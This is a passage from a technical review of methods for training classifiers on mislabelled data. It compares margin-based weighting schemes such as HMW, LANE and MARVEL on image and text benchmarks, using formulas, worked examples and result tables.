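The clear bird's score is about 20 times as high with the right label as with the wrong one. The third bird is the kind of hard clean example that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. The network misclassifies it, but the small runner-up gap keeps its score at 0.60. The fourth bird is also correctly labelled, but the network confuses it with one particular class. Its gap is large, so the exponential term lowers its score further. Many hard examples in CIFAR-10 are probably like the fourth bird, since cats are much easier to mistake for dogs than for ships.

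An ambiguous picture can also score higher with a wrong label than with the correct one. If the third bird were labelled "dog", its score would be 0.73. A small runner-up gap shows that the picture is ambiguous, but not whether its label is right.

### The cosine schedule

Both measurements become less informative as the network memorises wrong labels. AUM deals with this by stopping before the first drop in the learning rate. HMW keeps recording scores until the end of training but counts the early ones more. For a run of T epochs, the weight at epoch t is

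w(t) = [e^(c(1)) × score(1) + … + e^(c(t)) × score(t)] / [e^(c(1)) + … + e^(c(t))],

where c(j) = 1 + cos(πj/T).

The value of c(j) falls from 2 at the start of training to 0 at the end, so the first epoch counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as the last. The four quarters of training make up 49%, 29%, 14% and 8% of the final average. The method needs to store only one running sum per example, because the factors depend only on the epoch.

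Suppose the network memorises the clear bird's wrong label halfway through training, and the bird's score jumps from 0.04 to 0.78. By the end, a plain average would give the bird a weight of 0.41, while the schedule gives it 0.20. The schedule therefore halves the influence of the memorised label but does not remove it. It also gives more influence than a plain average would to any wrong label that the network predicts early.

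In an untrained network, each example is nearly the same distance from every class, so a and g are close to zero and every example gets a score of about ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. HMW therefore avoids the slow start of mean absolute error, where all weights begin near zero if there are many classes.

### What each part of HMW adds

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler ones on CIFAR-10. The table shows test accuracy in per cent and includes ordinary cross-entropy from their main experiment for reference.

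| Weights | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Asymmetric 10% | Asymmetric 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 82.7 | 57.9 | 88.8 | 81.7 |
| AUM only | 88.4 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 82.4 |
| AUM with cosine schedule | 91.7 | 82.1 | 92.5 | 85.1 |
| Full HMW | 93.2 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 91.0 |

At 50% symmetric noise, the schedule adds 14.2 points, more than AUM weights add on their own. A plain running average evidently gives the late, uninformative margins too much influence. At 30% asymmetric noise, AUM weights hardly help. The largest gain there, 5.9 points, comes from moving to the full method, which adds both the runner-up gap and the angles, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The calibrated calculation gives some reason to doubt that the gap is the main cause, since it should be a poor guide when errors concentrate on one class.

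Zhang and colleagues also switched off each measurement in turn on CIFAR-100 by setting its strength parameter to zero, and found that using both worked better than using either one. But setting a parameter to zero also limits how low the weights can go. With α = 0, the sigmoid term is always 0.5, so no weight can fall below 0.25. With β = 0, the exponential term is always 1, so no weight can fall below 0.5. Neither simplified version could come close to excluding an example, which may explain much of their disadvantage.

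### HMW with and without UNICON

The main experiment compared HMW with methods that also learn from suspicious examples without trusting their labels. One of them, DivideMix (2020), trains two networks, uses the losses to divide the examples into probably clean and probably mislabelled ones, and treats the second group as unlabelled data. UNICON works similarly but selects equal numbers of clean examples from each class. HMW can also supply weights for UNICON's training. The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues measured or reported.

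| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + HMW | DivideMix | UNICON | UNICON + HMW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 57.9 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.1 | 65.8 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 16.8 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 76.0 | 85.6 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.3 | 63.6 | 72.1 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
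| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 8.8 | 21.7 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 44.5 | 55.6 | 51.0 | 70.7 | 72.1 |

HMW improves greatly on cross-entropy, but at 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 it is still 27 points behind DivideMix. When four in five labels are wrong, a method that only lowers weights has few examples left to learn from, while DivideMix and UNICON can still use all the images.

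Adding HMW to UNICON changes little. Over the 14 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the average gain is 0.4 points, and accuracy falls in three of them. Only three gains are larger than half a point: 1.3 and 3.1 points at 90% symmetric noise on the two datasets, and 1.4 points at 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100. In all three cases, Zhang and colleagues' own UNICON runs had scored below the originally published results (90.8%, 44.8% and 74.8%), and adding HMW did not quite raise them to that level. They suggest that UNICON may already do something similar to HMW, and that its usual settings may not suit the combination.

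HMW also did well without UNICON on datasets whose label errors were not introduced deliberately. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.5%. HMW reached 78.0% on the 50-class part of WebVision, just above the best competing method's 77.8%. The HMW runs also used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. If the competing methods were trained without CutMix, it accounts for part of the gain.

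### Label-aware margins

HMW treats all wrong classes alike. Sosea and Caragea argue that some wrong labels are worse than others. If a text expresses anger, "fear" is closer to the truth than "joy", and they want a text with the closer label to keep more of its weight.

LANE trains two copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. The main network is the classifier, and the auxiliary network estimates how classes relate to one another. If the main network's margin on a text is negative, LANE divides it by a number w between 0 and 1:

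label-aware margin = margin / w.

Here w is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to the class with the largest logit among the other classes, which is the class that the main network predicts. Positive margins stay as they are.

Sosea and Caragea illustrate this with two texts labelled "fear". The first reads "The doctors do not have any options for him." In the second, a member of an online forum is grateful for its information and support. For both texts, the main network gives "fear" a logit of 1.2 and the highest logit is 1.8, so the ordinary margin is −0.6. The highest logit belongs to "anger" in the first text and "trust" in the second. The label-aware margin is −0.67 for the first and −1.15 for the second, which corresponds to w = 0.90 for "anger" and w = 0.52 for "trust".

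These values fit the intention, but the formula measures similarity only indirectly, because w also depends on how confident the auxiliary network's prediction is. If that network gave "trust" a probability near 1 for the forum member's text, w would be close to 1 and the margin would hardly change, even though the label "fear" would then be most clearly wrong. The formula can also penalise a hard clean example. If the auxiliary network has learned the correct label and the main network has not, w might be 0.05. A margin of −0.6 then becomes −12, and one such value can dominate an average over many epochs.

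### A weight based on the negative averages

LANE averages each example's label-aware margins from the start of training, without favouring early epochs. It then looks at the examples whose average is negative, and computes the mean μ and variance σ² of these negative averages. An example with average A gets the weight

w(A) = exp[−(A − μ)² / (2σ²)] if A < μ,

w(A) = 1 if A ≥ μ.

Like MARVEL+, LANE sets weights using the left half of a Gaussian curve. MARVEL+ starts lowering weights at the median of all margins, so it always affects half of the examples. LANE keeps every example whose average margin is positive at full weight. It does the same for roughly the less negative half of the remaining examples, which Sosea and Caragea consider hard but correctly labelled.

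Suppose five texts in a mini-batch have the negative averages −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −2.0 and −2.8. The mean is −1.2 and the variance is 1.04. The first three texts keep a weight of 1, the fourth gets exp(−0.64/2.08) = 0.74, and the fifth, the most suspicious, still gets exp(−2.56/2.08) = 0.29. In the published algorithm, μ and σ² come from the current mini-batch, so a text's weight also depends on the other texts in the batch. If only one text has a negative average, that average equals the mean and the text keeps its full weight.

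Multiplying all the negative averages by the same number would not change any weight, since μ and σ would scale by the same factor. Dividing by w therefore affects the weights only because it enlarges some margins more than others.

The main network also learns from a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. The weights do not apply to this loss or to the auxiliary network's training. A mislabelled text with a weight near zero therefore still trains the main network to represent it like the texts that share its wrong label.

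### Results on ten text datasets

Sosea and Caragea tested LANE on four emotion datasets, three sets of reviews with five sentiment levels, and three sets of texts labelled by topic. They ran the tests with the original labels and again with the labels of 20% or 40% of the training texts shuffled at random. The table compares LANE with ordinary BERT and with AUM removal. The scores are percentages averaged over five runs, using F1 for the first six datasets and accuracy for the others. At 40% noise, ordinary BERT did not converge on any dataset.

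| Dataset (classes) | Original: BERT | AUM | LANE | 20% noise: BERT | AUM | LANE | 40% noise: AUM | LANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues (32) | 58.5 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| GoEmotions (27) | 63.6 | 63.1 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 20.5 |
| ISEAR (7) | 71.5 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 40.4 | 27.8 | 35.1 |
| CancerEMO (8) | 75.8 | 76.0 | 78.2 | 46.7 | 49.8 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
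| RCV1 news (105) | 56.8 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 44.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| SciHTC papers (80) | 32.5 | 31.2 | 34.1 | 24.5 | 27.4 | 30.5 | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| SST-5 film reviews (5) | 56.3 | 56.4 | 58.9 | 48.9 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 42.6 | 45.7 |
| Amazon reviews (5) | 67.5 | 66.4 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 56.8 |
| Yelp reviews (5) | 65.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 52.6 | 56.2 |
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 75.4 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 46.3 |

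LANE beats AUM removal every time, by an average of 2.9 points on the original labels, 2.0 at 20% noise and 4.8 at 40%. LANE's gains over ordinary training on the original labels are about the same with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. LANE scored higher than the label-correction method of Xu, Niu and colleagues (2025) on four of five datasets with original labels, but never by more than 0.7 points.

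With added noise, BERT's score on Empathetic Dialogues fell from 58.5 to 11.6. This drop is puzzling because four labels in five were still correct, each wrong label was rare, and *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) had concluded that BERT already copes well with random label noise. LANE recovered only about four of the 47 points that BERT lost.

Sosea and Caragea also tested noise that favours similar classes, apparently at the same 20% rate. Under their formula, about 64% of mislabelled one-star reviews become two-star reviews. With this noise, BERT scored 50.3 on Empathetic Dialogues, far higher than with random noise. Errors concentrated in a few classes are usually harder to handle than evenly spread ones, so the lower score under random noise suggests that something else went wrong in those runs. LANE should have its greatest advantage when errors follow class similarity, but although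 it came first on all five datasets in this test, it beat the best competing method by only 0.2 to 0.9 points.

LANE needs about 1.8 times the compute of ordinary BERT training because it also trains an auxiliary network. The contrastive loss uses reworded copies of each text, which enlarge a batch from 32 texts to 256. The factor of 1.8 is therefore presumably relative to ordinary training with equally large batches.

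### How LANE distributes its weights

To check whether wrong labels receive low weights, Sosea and Caragea plotted the weights on RCV1, Amazon reviews and SciHTC at 20% noise. The weights of wrong labels clustered near zero, and on RCV1 more than 40% of them were below 0.1. Most correct labels had weights between about 0.4 and 0.9.

However, the plotted weights differ from those LANE used in training because the plots apply the Gaussian formula without its cut-off. In training, every example above the mean has a weight of exactly 1, so the plots make LANE appear to down-weight correctly labelled examples more than it did. The plots show that the averages separate the two groups, but not how strongly LANE reduced the influence of wrong labels.

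That reduction has a limit. A weight below 0.1 requires an average more than 2.15 standard deviations below the mean, and at most 18% of any set of numbers can be that far below their own mean. If 40% of the wrong labels had such weights in training, the texts with those weights would make up about 8% of all texts, and at least 45% of all texts would need negative averages. That is conceivable on RCV1, which has 105 topics, but on easier datasets most wrong labels must keep a substantial weight.

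### The comparison with DivideMix

Sosea and Caragea report that LANE beats DivideMix by 69.7% to 60.7% on Amazon reviews, 69.2% to 64.7% on Yelp and 78.4% to 69.2% on Yahoo Answers. They do not state the noise rate for this comparison, but LANE's three scores are identical to its scores on the original labels, so the comparison presumably used those labels.

But then DivideMix did worse than ordinary BERT on all three datasets, by 6.8 points on Amazon reviews and 6.2 on Yahoo Answers. Perhaps DivideMix, which was designed for images, transfers badly to text. Or its scores may come from runs with 20% noise. LANE's scores at that noise rate are 63.1%, 65.2% and 68.9%, which would reduce its lead to 2.4 points on Amazon reviews and 0.5 on Yelp, and put DivideMix slightly ahead on Yahoo Answers. Until the noise setting is clear, the comparison is weak evidence that LANE is better.

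### Soft weights or removal

Both papers argue that soft weights are safer than removal because hard clean examples stay in training. Research on unlabelled data offers some support. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) studied pseudo-labels, which are a network's own predictions used as labels. On a toy dataset, a strict confidence threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. A looser, adaptive threshold kept more of them, but about 16% of the pseudo-labels it used were wrong. They instead used a half-Gaussian to weight pseudo-labels below the mean confidence, the shape LANE later used.

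The argument against soft weights is that a small weight delays memorisation without preventing it. If we give the mislabelled bird in the ten-bird model a constant weight of 0.1, the model still memorises the label, but after roughly 500 steps instead of 34. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments on real networks, with consistent results. A weight of 0.1 may work as well as removing the example in a short run, but not in a long one.

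A weight can also reach zero without the example being permanently removed. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Zhang and colleagues, analyses a scheme that uses trusted labels and replaces negative weights with zero. The signal that keeps mislabelled examples out is proportional to the network's errors on the trusted examples, so it disappears once the network has fitted them. In a test with two classes of MNIST digits, the weights of mislabelled examples then drifted slightly above zero. The sigmoid and Gaussian weights of HMW and LANE approach zero but never reach it.

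LANE's ablation comes closest to a direct test. In one variant, Sosea and Caragea replaced the label-aware margins with ordinary ones, which gives soft weights based on AUM. In another, they set all weights to 1 and kept the rest of the method.

| Method | Original: Empathetic Dialogues | SciHTC | Amazon | RCV1 | 20% noise: Empathetic Dialogues | SciHTC | Amazon | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
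| AUM removal | 58.2 | 31.2 | 66.1 | 56.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 62.4 | 47.6 |
| LANE, ordinary margins | 58.7 | 32.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 45.2 |
| LANE, all weights 1 | 59.1 | 32.1 | 68.2 | 57.9 | 13.8 | 29.3 | 61.3 | 46.2 |
| Full LANE | 60.8 | 34.1 | 69.7 | 59.3 | 15.9 | 30.5 | 63.1 | 49.4 |

On the original labels, soft weights from ordinary margins beat AUM removal on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. At 20% noise, they are ahead on two datasets but behind by 1.2 points on Amazon reviews and 2.4 on RCV1. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs. The soft weights also had the advantage of the contrastive loss, which AUM removal did not use.

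The variant without weights provides stronger evidence against soft weighting. It scored higher than the variant with ordinary margins in six of the eight columns, so the soft weights usually made the network slightly worse. At 20% noise, it also achieved about half of full LANE's average gain over ordinary BERT, so much of that gain comes from the contrastive loss and the reworded texts. The weights helped consistently only with label-aware margins. However, the experiment used a gentle weight function, and a steeper one based on ordinary margins might have done better.

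Sosea and Caragea also ran HMW on all ten text datasets, so soft weights can be compared with AUM removal more broadly. On average, HMW scored 0.6 points higher than AUM removal on the original labels, 0.2 lower at 20% noise and 0.7 higher at 40%. Most of its lead on the original labels comes from Yahoo Answers, where it scored 4.4 points higher.

The results on images are more mixed. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, HMW reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for AUM removal and 52.1% for MARVEL. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, HMW reached 21.7%, while AUM removal reached 31.7% and MARVEL 31.3%, both with a smaller network. Weighting by AUM alone did especially badly on CIFAR-10, reaching 67.9% at 50% symmetric noise, whereas AUM removal had reached 87.5% at 40% noise and 82.1% at 60%.

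When the margins are recorded may matter more here than whether examples are weighted or removed. AUM removal stops recording before the learning rate drops, then trains a new network that has not memorised anything. With a running average, the same network sets the weights and memorises the labels. As it fits a wrong label, the example's margin rises, which raises its weight and makes the network fit the label faster. A cleaner experiment would be to record the margins once, up to the epoch where AUM removal stops, then train one new network with soft weights and another without the suspicious examples.

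## Choosing how strongly to down-weight

Every method described so far has at least one setting that determines how much a low margin reduces a sample's weight, such as α and β in HMW, q in generalised cross-entropy or the wait period in MARVEL. If the down-weighting is too weak, the network still memorises wrong labels, and if it is too strong, hard clean examples lose influence as well. The best setting depends on the noise and the number of classes, and few users have enough clean labels to find it by trial and error.

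### What a strength parameter does

The sigmoid term in HMW is 1/(1 + e^(−αm)) for an example with margin m, which always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong, that every correctly labelled example has a margin of 0.1 and that every mislabelled one has a margin of −0.1. If the sigmoid term alone sets the weights, they are:

| Strength α | Weight at 0.1 | Weight at −0.1 | Ratio | Wrong labels' share of total weight |
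|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.1 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 22,000 | 0.003% |

The ratio of the two weights is e^(0.1α). With a strength of α = 1, training is almost the same as with equal weights. With α = 100, the sigmoid is close to a step function, so the weighting effectively removes examples instead of down-weighting them. A hard clean example with a margin of −0.1 is then removed along with the mislabelled ones.

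A high strength also magnifies differences in margin that carry no information. At a strength of 100, a margin of −0.03 lowers the sigmoid term from 0.5 to 0.05, and an untrained network can easily produce a margin of that size by chance.

### The settings used for HMW

Zhang and colleagues set α and β to the same value in each of their main experiments. They trained with cross-entropy, symmetric cross-entropy (a weighted sum of cross-entropy and mean absolute error) and UNICON.

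| Training method | Dataset and noise | α and β |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All datasets and noise rates | 100 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all noise rates | 100 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | ANIMAL-10N | 10 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | WebVision, 50 classes | 1 |
| UNICON | CIFAR-10, up to 50% | 1 |
| UNICON | CIFAR-10, above 50% | 100 |
| UNICON | CIFAR-100, symmetric, up to 50% | 0.1 |
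| UNICON | CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 1 |
| UNICON | CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 100 |
| UNICON | CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 1 |

These settings help explain why HMW added so little to UNICON. With both strengths at 0.1, the formula gives every example a weight between 0.69 and 0.76, whatever its margin. On CIFAR-100 with 20% and 50% symmetric noise, HMW therefore trained UNICON with almost equal weights, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Two of the three gains above half a point came at 90% noise, where the strength was 100.

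The UNICON settings also require the user to know the approximate noise rate. On CIFAR-100, the choice between strengths of 0.1, 1 and 100 depends on whether the rate is nearest 50%, 80% or 90%. Researchers who add the noise themselves know the rate, but the owner of a scraped dataset has to estimate it, for example by checking a sample of labels by hand. Cross-entropy is easier to tune because a strength of 100 worked at noise rates from about 8% to 90%.

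Zhang and colleagues also varied each strength in turn, trying ten values from 0 to 5,000 while keeping the other at 50. They trained on CIFAR-100 using cross-entropy, with 20% and 80% symmetric noise. Without weights, test accuracy fell steeply late in training. Larger strengths reduced this overfitting, and the researchers recommend larger values at 80% noise.

The benefit of raising α must eventually level off. When α is very large, the sigmoid term is 1 in epochs when the network predicts the labelled class and 0 in the others. Its average over training is then the share of epochs in which the network predicted that class, with early epochs counting more. Raising α further cannot directly change that share, so a mislabelled example that the network has memorised for part of the run keeps some weight however large α is.

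### More classes, lower starting margins

The number of classes matters because the soft margin compares one logit with all the others together. Ou and Zhang treated the logits of an untrained network as independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ². For k classes, the average soft margin is then approximately

−ln(k − 1) − σ²/2 + (e^(σ²) − 1) / [2(k − 1)].

If all the logits were equal, the soft margin would be exactly −ln(k − 1). Random variation lowers it further, because a high logit adds more to the sum of exponentials than an equally low one takes away. The last term is a small correction for fluctuations in the sum. With σ = 1, which is typical of networks with normalisation layers, the averages are

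10 classes: −2.20 − 0.50 + 0.10 = −2.60,

100 classes: −4.60 − 0.50 + 0.01 = −5.09.

At these soft margins, mean absolute error gives an example a weight of 0.064 with ten classes but only 0.006 with 100, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Cross-entropy gives 0.93 and 0.99, so it has no such difficulty. (The ordinary margin also depends less on the number of classes. Under the same assumptions it starts at about −1.5 with ten classes and −2.5 with 100.)

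The effect on training can be severe even without label noise. On clean CIFAR-10, mean absolute error reached a test accuracy of 91.9%, about a point below cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100, it reached 9.9%, compared with 71.0% for cross-entropy. Its training accuracy there was 10.3%, so the network was underfitting. The network was large enough for the task, since it fitted CIFAR-100 almost perfectly with cross-entropy.

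Ou and Zhang estimated that mean absolute error changed the network's parameters about 300 times less than cross-entropy did over the CIFAR-100 run. The schedule brought the learning rate close to zero before most examples had gained much weight. Raising the learning rate would be an awkward fix because an example's weight rises about 41-fold as its soft margin climbs from −5.09 to 0, so a rate high enough early in training could be far too high later.

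Weights can also start large and shrink too soon, as they do with normalised cross-entropy. This loss divides the cross-entropy for the labelled class by the sum of the cross-entropies for all classes. It reached only 29.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. A weighted sum of normalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error reached 68.3%, because normalised cross-entropy gives large updates early in training and mean absolute error gives them later.

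### Shifting and scaling the weight function

Ou and Zhang proposed two repairs that leave the network and the data alone. Let w be the original weight function, E the size of the average initial soft margin (5.1 for CIFAR-100) and τ a strength parameter. For an example with soft margin Δ, the new weights are

shifted: w(Δ + E − τ),

scaled: w(Δ × τ/E).

Both repairs give an average untrained example the weight that w assigns to a soft margin of −τ, regardless of the number of classes. With τ = 2.6, a task with 100 classes therefore starts with about the same weights as a task with ten. The table shows the repairs applied to mean absolute error with τ = 2.6.

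| Soft margin | Original weight | Shifted | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| −5.1 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.070 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

Shifting moves the curve left, so examples lose most of their weight around the point where the network starts to classify them correctly. Scaling stretches the curve and keeps the peak at zero, so correctly labelled examples still influence training. Both fixes also raise the weight at a margin of −8, where mislabelled examples are likely to be later in training. A larger τ lowers that weight again but slows early training.

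The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. The cross-entropy results come from an earlier paper, which includes no tests with human labels.

| Loss | Clean | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% | Human 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.3 | 39.9 | 7.6 | 40.2 | – |
| Mean absolute error | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Shifted | 68.6 | 50.0 | 13.1 | 39.8 | 47.9 |
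| Scaled | 71.0 | 60.6 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 54.7 |

The network barely trains with the unscaled loss, but the scaled loss matches cross-entropy on clean labels and beats it by more than 20 points at 40% symmetric noise. Shifting does worse in every column. Ou and Zhang also report a lower figure of 44.6% for shifting at 40% symmetric noise, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

On WebVision, they varied the number of classes and ran each setting once:

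| Classes | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Shifted | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4 | 3.7 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| 200 | 70.3 | 0.5 | 59.3 | 71.9 |
| 400 | 70.2 | 0.25 | 47.3 | 71.9 |

With 200 and 400 classes, training with unmodified mean absolute error did no better than guessing. Scaling fixed this, but it beat cross-entropy by at most 1.7 points, far less than with artificial noise.

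The repairs still need tuning. Ou and Zhang chose τ separately for each type and rate of noise. For the scaled loss on CIFAR-100, they raised τ from 2.0 on clean labels to 2.6 at 20% symmetric noise and 3.0 at 60%. On WebVision, they lowered it from 2.0 for 50 classes to 1.6 for 400. The formula for the initial soft margin narrows the search, but the best value still depends on the noise.

### MARVEL's warm-up and wait period

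Lin and Bradic choose the length of MARVEL's warm-up from an ordinary training run with cross-entropy. If they have a clean validation set, they end the warm-up where validation accuracy peaks. Otherwise, they end it where training accuracy stops rising quickly, which they take as the start of the apex phase. Both rules gave 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, the validation rule gave 50 epochs and the training rule gave 40.

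The difference hardly mattered, as these test accuracies for different warm-ups show:

| Dataset and noise | 20 epochs | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 88.9 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 55.3 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 20% | 67.4 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 67.4 |

All these warm-ups ended well before the first learning-rate drop at epoch 80 or 100, and the networks started from random parameters. The tolerance probably does not extend to pretrained networks, which memorise wrong labels much sooner.

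The wait period is MARVEL's strength parameter, with a shorter wait removing more examples. Lin and Bradic chose it by cross-validation on the noisy labels: they train on part of the data, measure accuracy on the rest and keep the wait period that scores best. They selected these values, in epochs:

| Dataset | Symmetric 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Asymmetric 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
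| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 7 |

The harder dataset needs a longer wait because the network misclassifies more of its correctly labelled examples several times in a row. Within a dataset, more noise usually shortens the wait. Lin and Bradic suggest this is because a misclassified example is more likely to have a wrong label when there is more noise.

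A rough calculation supports this explanation. Going from 20% to 60% noise raises the odds that a given label is wrong from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. If, as before, the network gives a mislabelled example a negative margin in 90% of epochs and a hard clean one in 50%, each additional negative margin multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and three multiply them by about six. The selected wait fell by a similar amount, two epochs on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The close match is partly luck, because real margins in successive epochs are not independent.

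At 80% noise, the pattern reverses on CIFAR-10. Lin and Bradic suggest that a short wait would leave only a few easy examples to learn from.

This procedure uses no clean labels, but it does use some knowledge of the noise. For CIFAR-10, Lin and Bradic searched between 4 and 12 epochs at most noise rates but between 10 and 26 at 80%. A user who did not know the noise was that heavy might not have tried 22. On CIFAR-100 with 20% and 40% symmetric noise, the value of 19 was the longest wait they tried, so a longer one might have been better.

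Small errors in the wait period do little harm. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 88.4% for waits of 6 to 12 epochs. With 40% asymmetric noise, it stayed between 88.7% and 89.4% for waits of 4 to 10.

### Fitted and fixed thresholds

LANE computes its threshold and spread from the negative average margins, so it doesn't need to search for them. Sosea and Caragea compared this with fixed thresholds of 0 and −1, both with a spread of 1. The table shows all three versions applied to the five average margins from the earlier LANE example.

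| Average margin | Threshold 0 | Threshold −1 | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| −2.8 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The fitted weights do not depend on the scale of the margins, whereas a fixed threshold needs retuning for each network and dataset.

On Yelp reviews, the fitted threshold scored 65.2%, compared with 64.4% for a threshold of 0 and 64.1% for −1. On Yahoo Answers, the scores were 68.9%, 68.1% and 65.1%. The fitted scores match LANE's main results at 20% noise, which varied by 2.5 to 3.1 points between runs. Only the 3.8-point lead over −1 on Yahoo Answers exceeds that variation. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the fitted threshold to 0 on accuracy alone, but fitting did not lower accuracy on either dataset.

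Fitting the strength to the data does not test whether that strength is right. LANE's formula depends only on the shape of the distribution of negative averages. If the data were clean, all the examples with negative averages would be hard but correctly labelled, and LANE would still lower the weights of those below the mean.

### Validation on noisy labels

The usual way to choose a setting is to train with several values and compare accuracy on held-out examples. If the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels, the comparison can still work. Let A be a network's true accuracy, k the number of classes and η the rate of symmetric noise. The network agrees with a held-out label in two cases:

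1. The prediction and the label are both right, which has probability A(1 − η).
2. The prediction is wrong, and the label happens to be wrong in the same way. This has probability (1 − A) × η/(k − 1).

Adding these gives the expected accuracy on the noisy labels:

noisy accuracy = η/(k − 1) + A × [1 − ηk/(k − 1)].

If η is below (k − 1)/k, the factor multiplying A is positive, so the network with the higher true accuracy also has the higher expected noisy accuracy. With ten classes, the limit is again 90%. The networks must not have trained on the held-out examples, because memorising the wrong labels would raise their scores.

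Label noise makes differences between settings harder to detect. With ten classes, a true difference of five points in accuracy between two settings shrinks to 2.8 points at 40% noise and 0.6 points at 80%. On 5,000 held-out examples at 80% noise, the standard error of a single network's noisy accuracy is about half a point, so noisy validation can identify bad settings but can't distinguish good settings from slightly better ones.

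Asymmetric noise can put two networks in the wrong order even with unlimited data. Suppose that 40% of each class's labels change to one other class, the flip class. Network X has a true accuracy of 80%, and all its errors go to the flip class. Network Y has a true accuracy of 85%, and none of its errors do. Their noisy accuracies are

X: 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.56,

Y: 0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.51.

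We would choose X if we used noisy validation data, although Y's true accuracy is five points higher. If none of Y's errors were predictions of the flip class, Y would need a true accuracy above 93.3% to be chosen.

If the held-out labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, tuning on them is likely to favour weak down-weighting. A network that has learned the wrong labels tends to predict them on held-out examples too, where they count as correct. Human label noise carries the same risk, because annotators who mistake certain cats for dogs in the training set will do so in the held-out set.

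In practice, the candidates may be similar enough for the method to work. Lin and Bradic chose a six-epoch wait, which gave the highest test accuracy of the four values they later compared on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. Checking some held-out labels by hand is safer. With 500 correct labels, the measured accuracy of a network that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, however noisy the rest of the data is.

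### Learning the weight function

A full search over nine values each for α and β would take 81 training runs. Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns the weight function during a single run. A small network with one hidden layer of 100 units takes an example's cross-entropy loss as input and outputs the example's weight. Since this loss depends only on the soft margin, the learned weight is also a function of the soft margin.

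The method needs a small set of held-out examples, originally with clean labels. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples, compute their weights and make a trial update to the classifier.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on a batch of held-out examples, and adjust the weight network to lower that loss.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial, and update it using the new weights.

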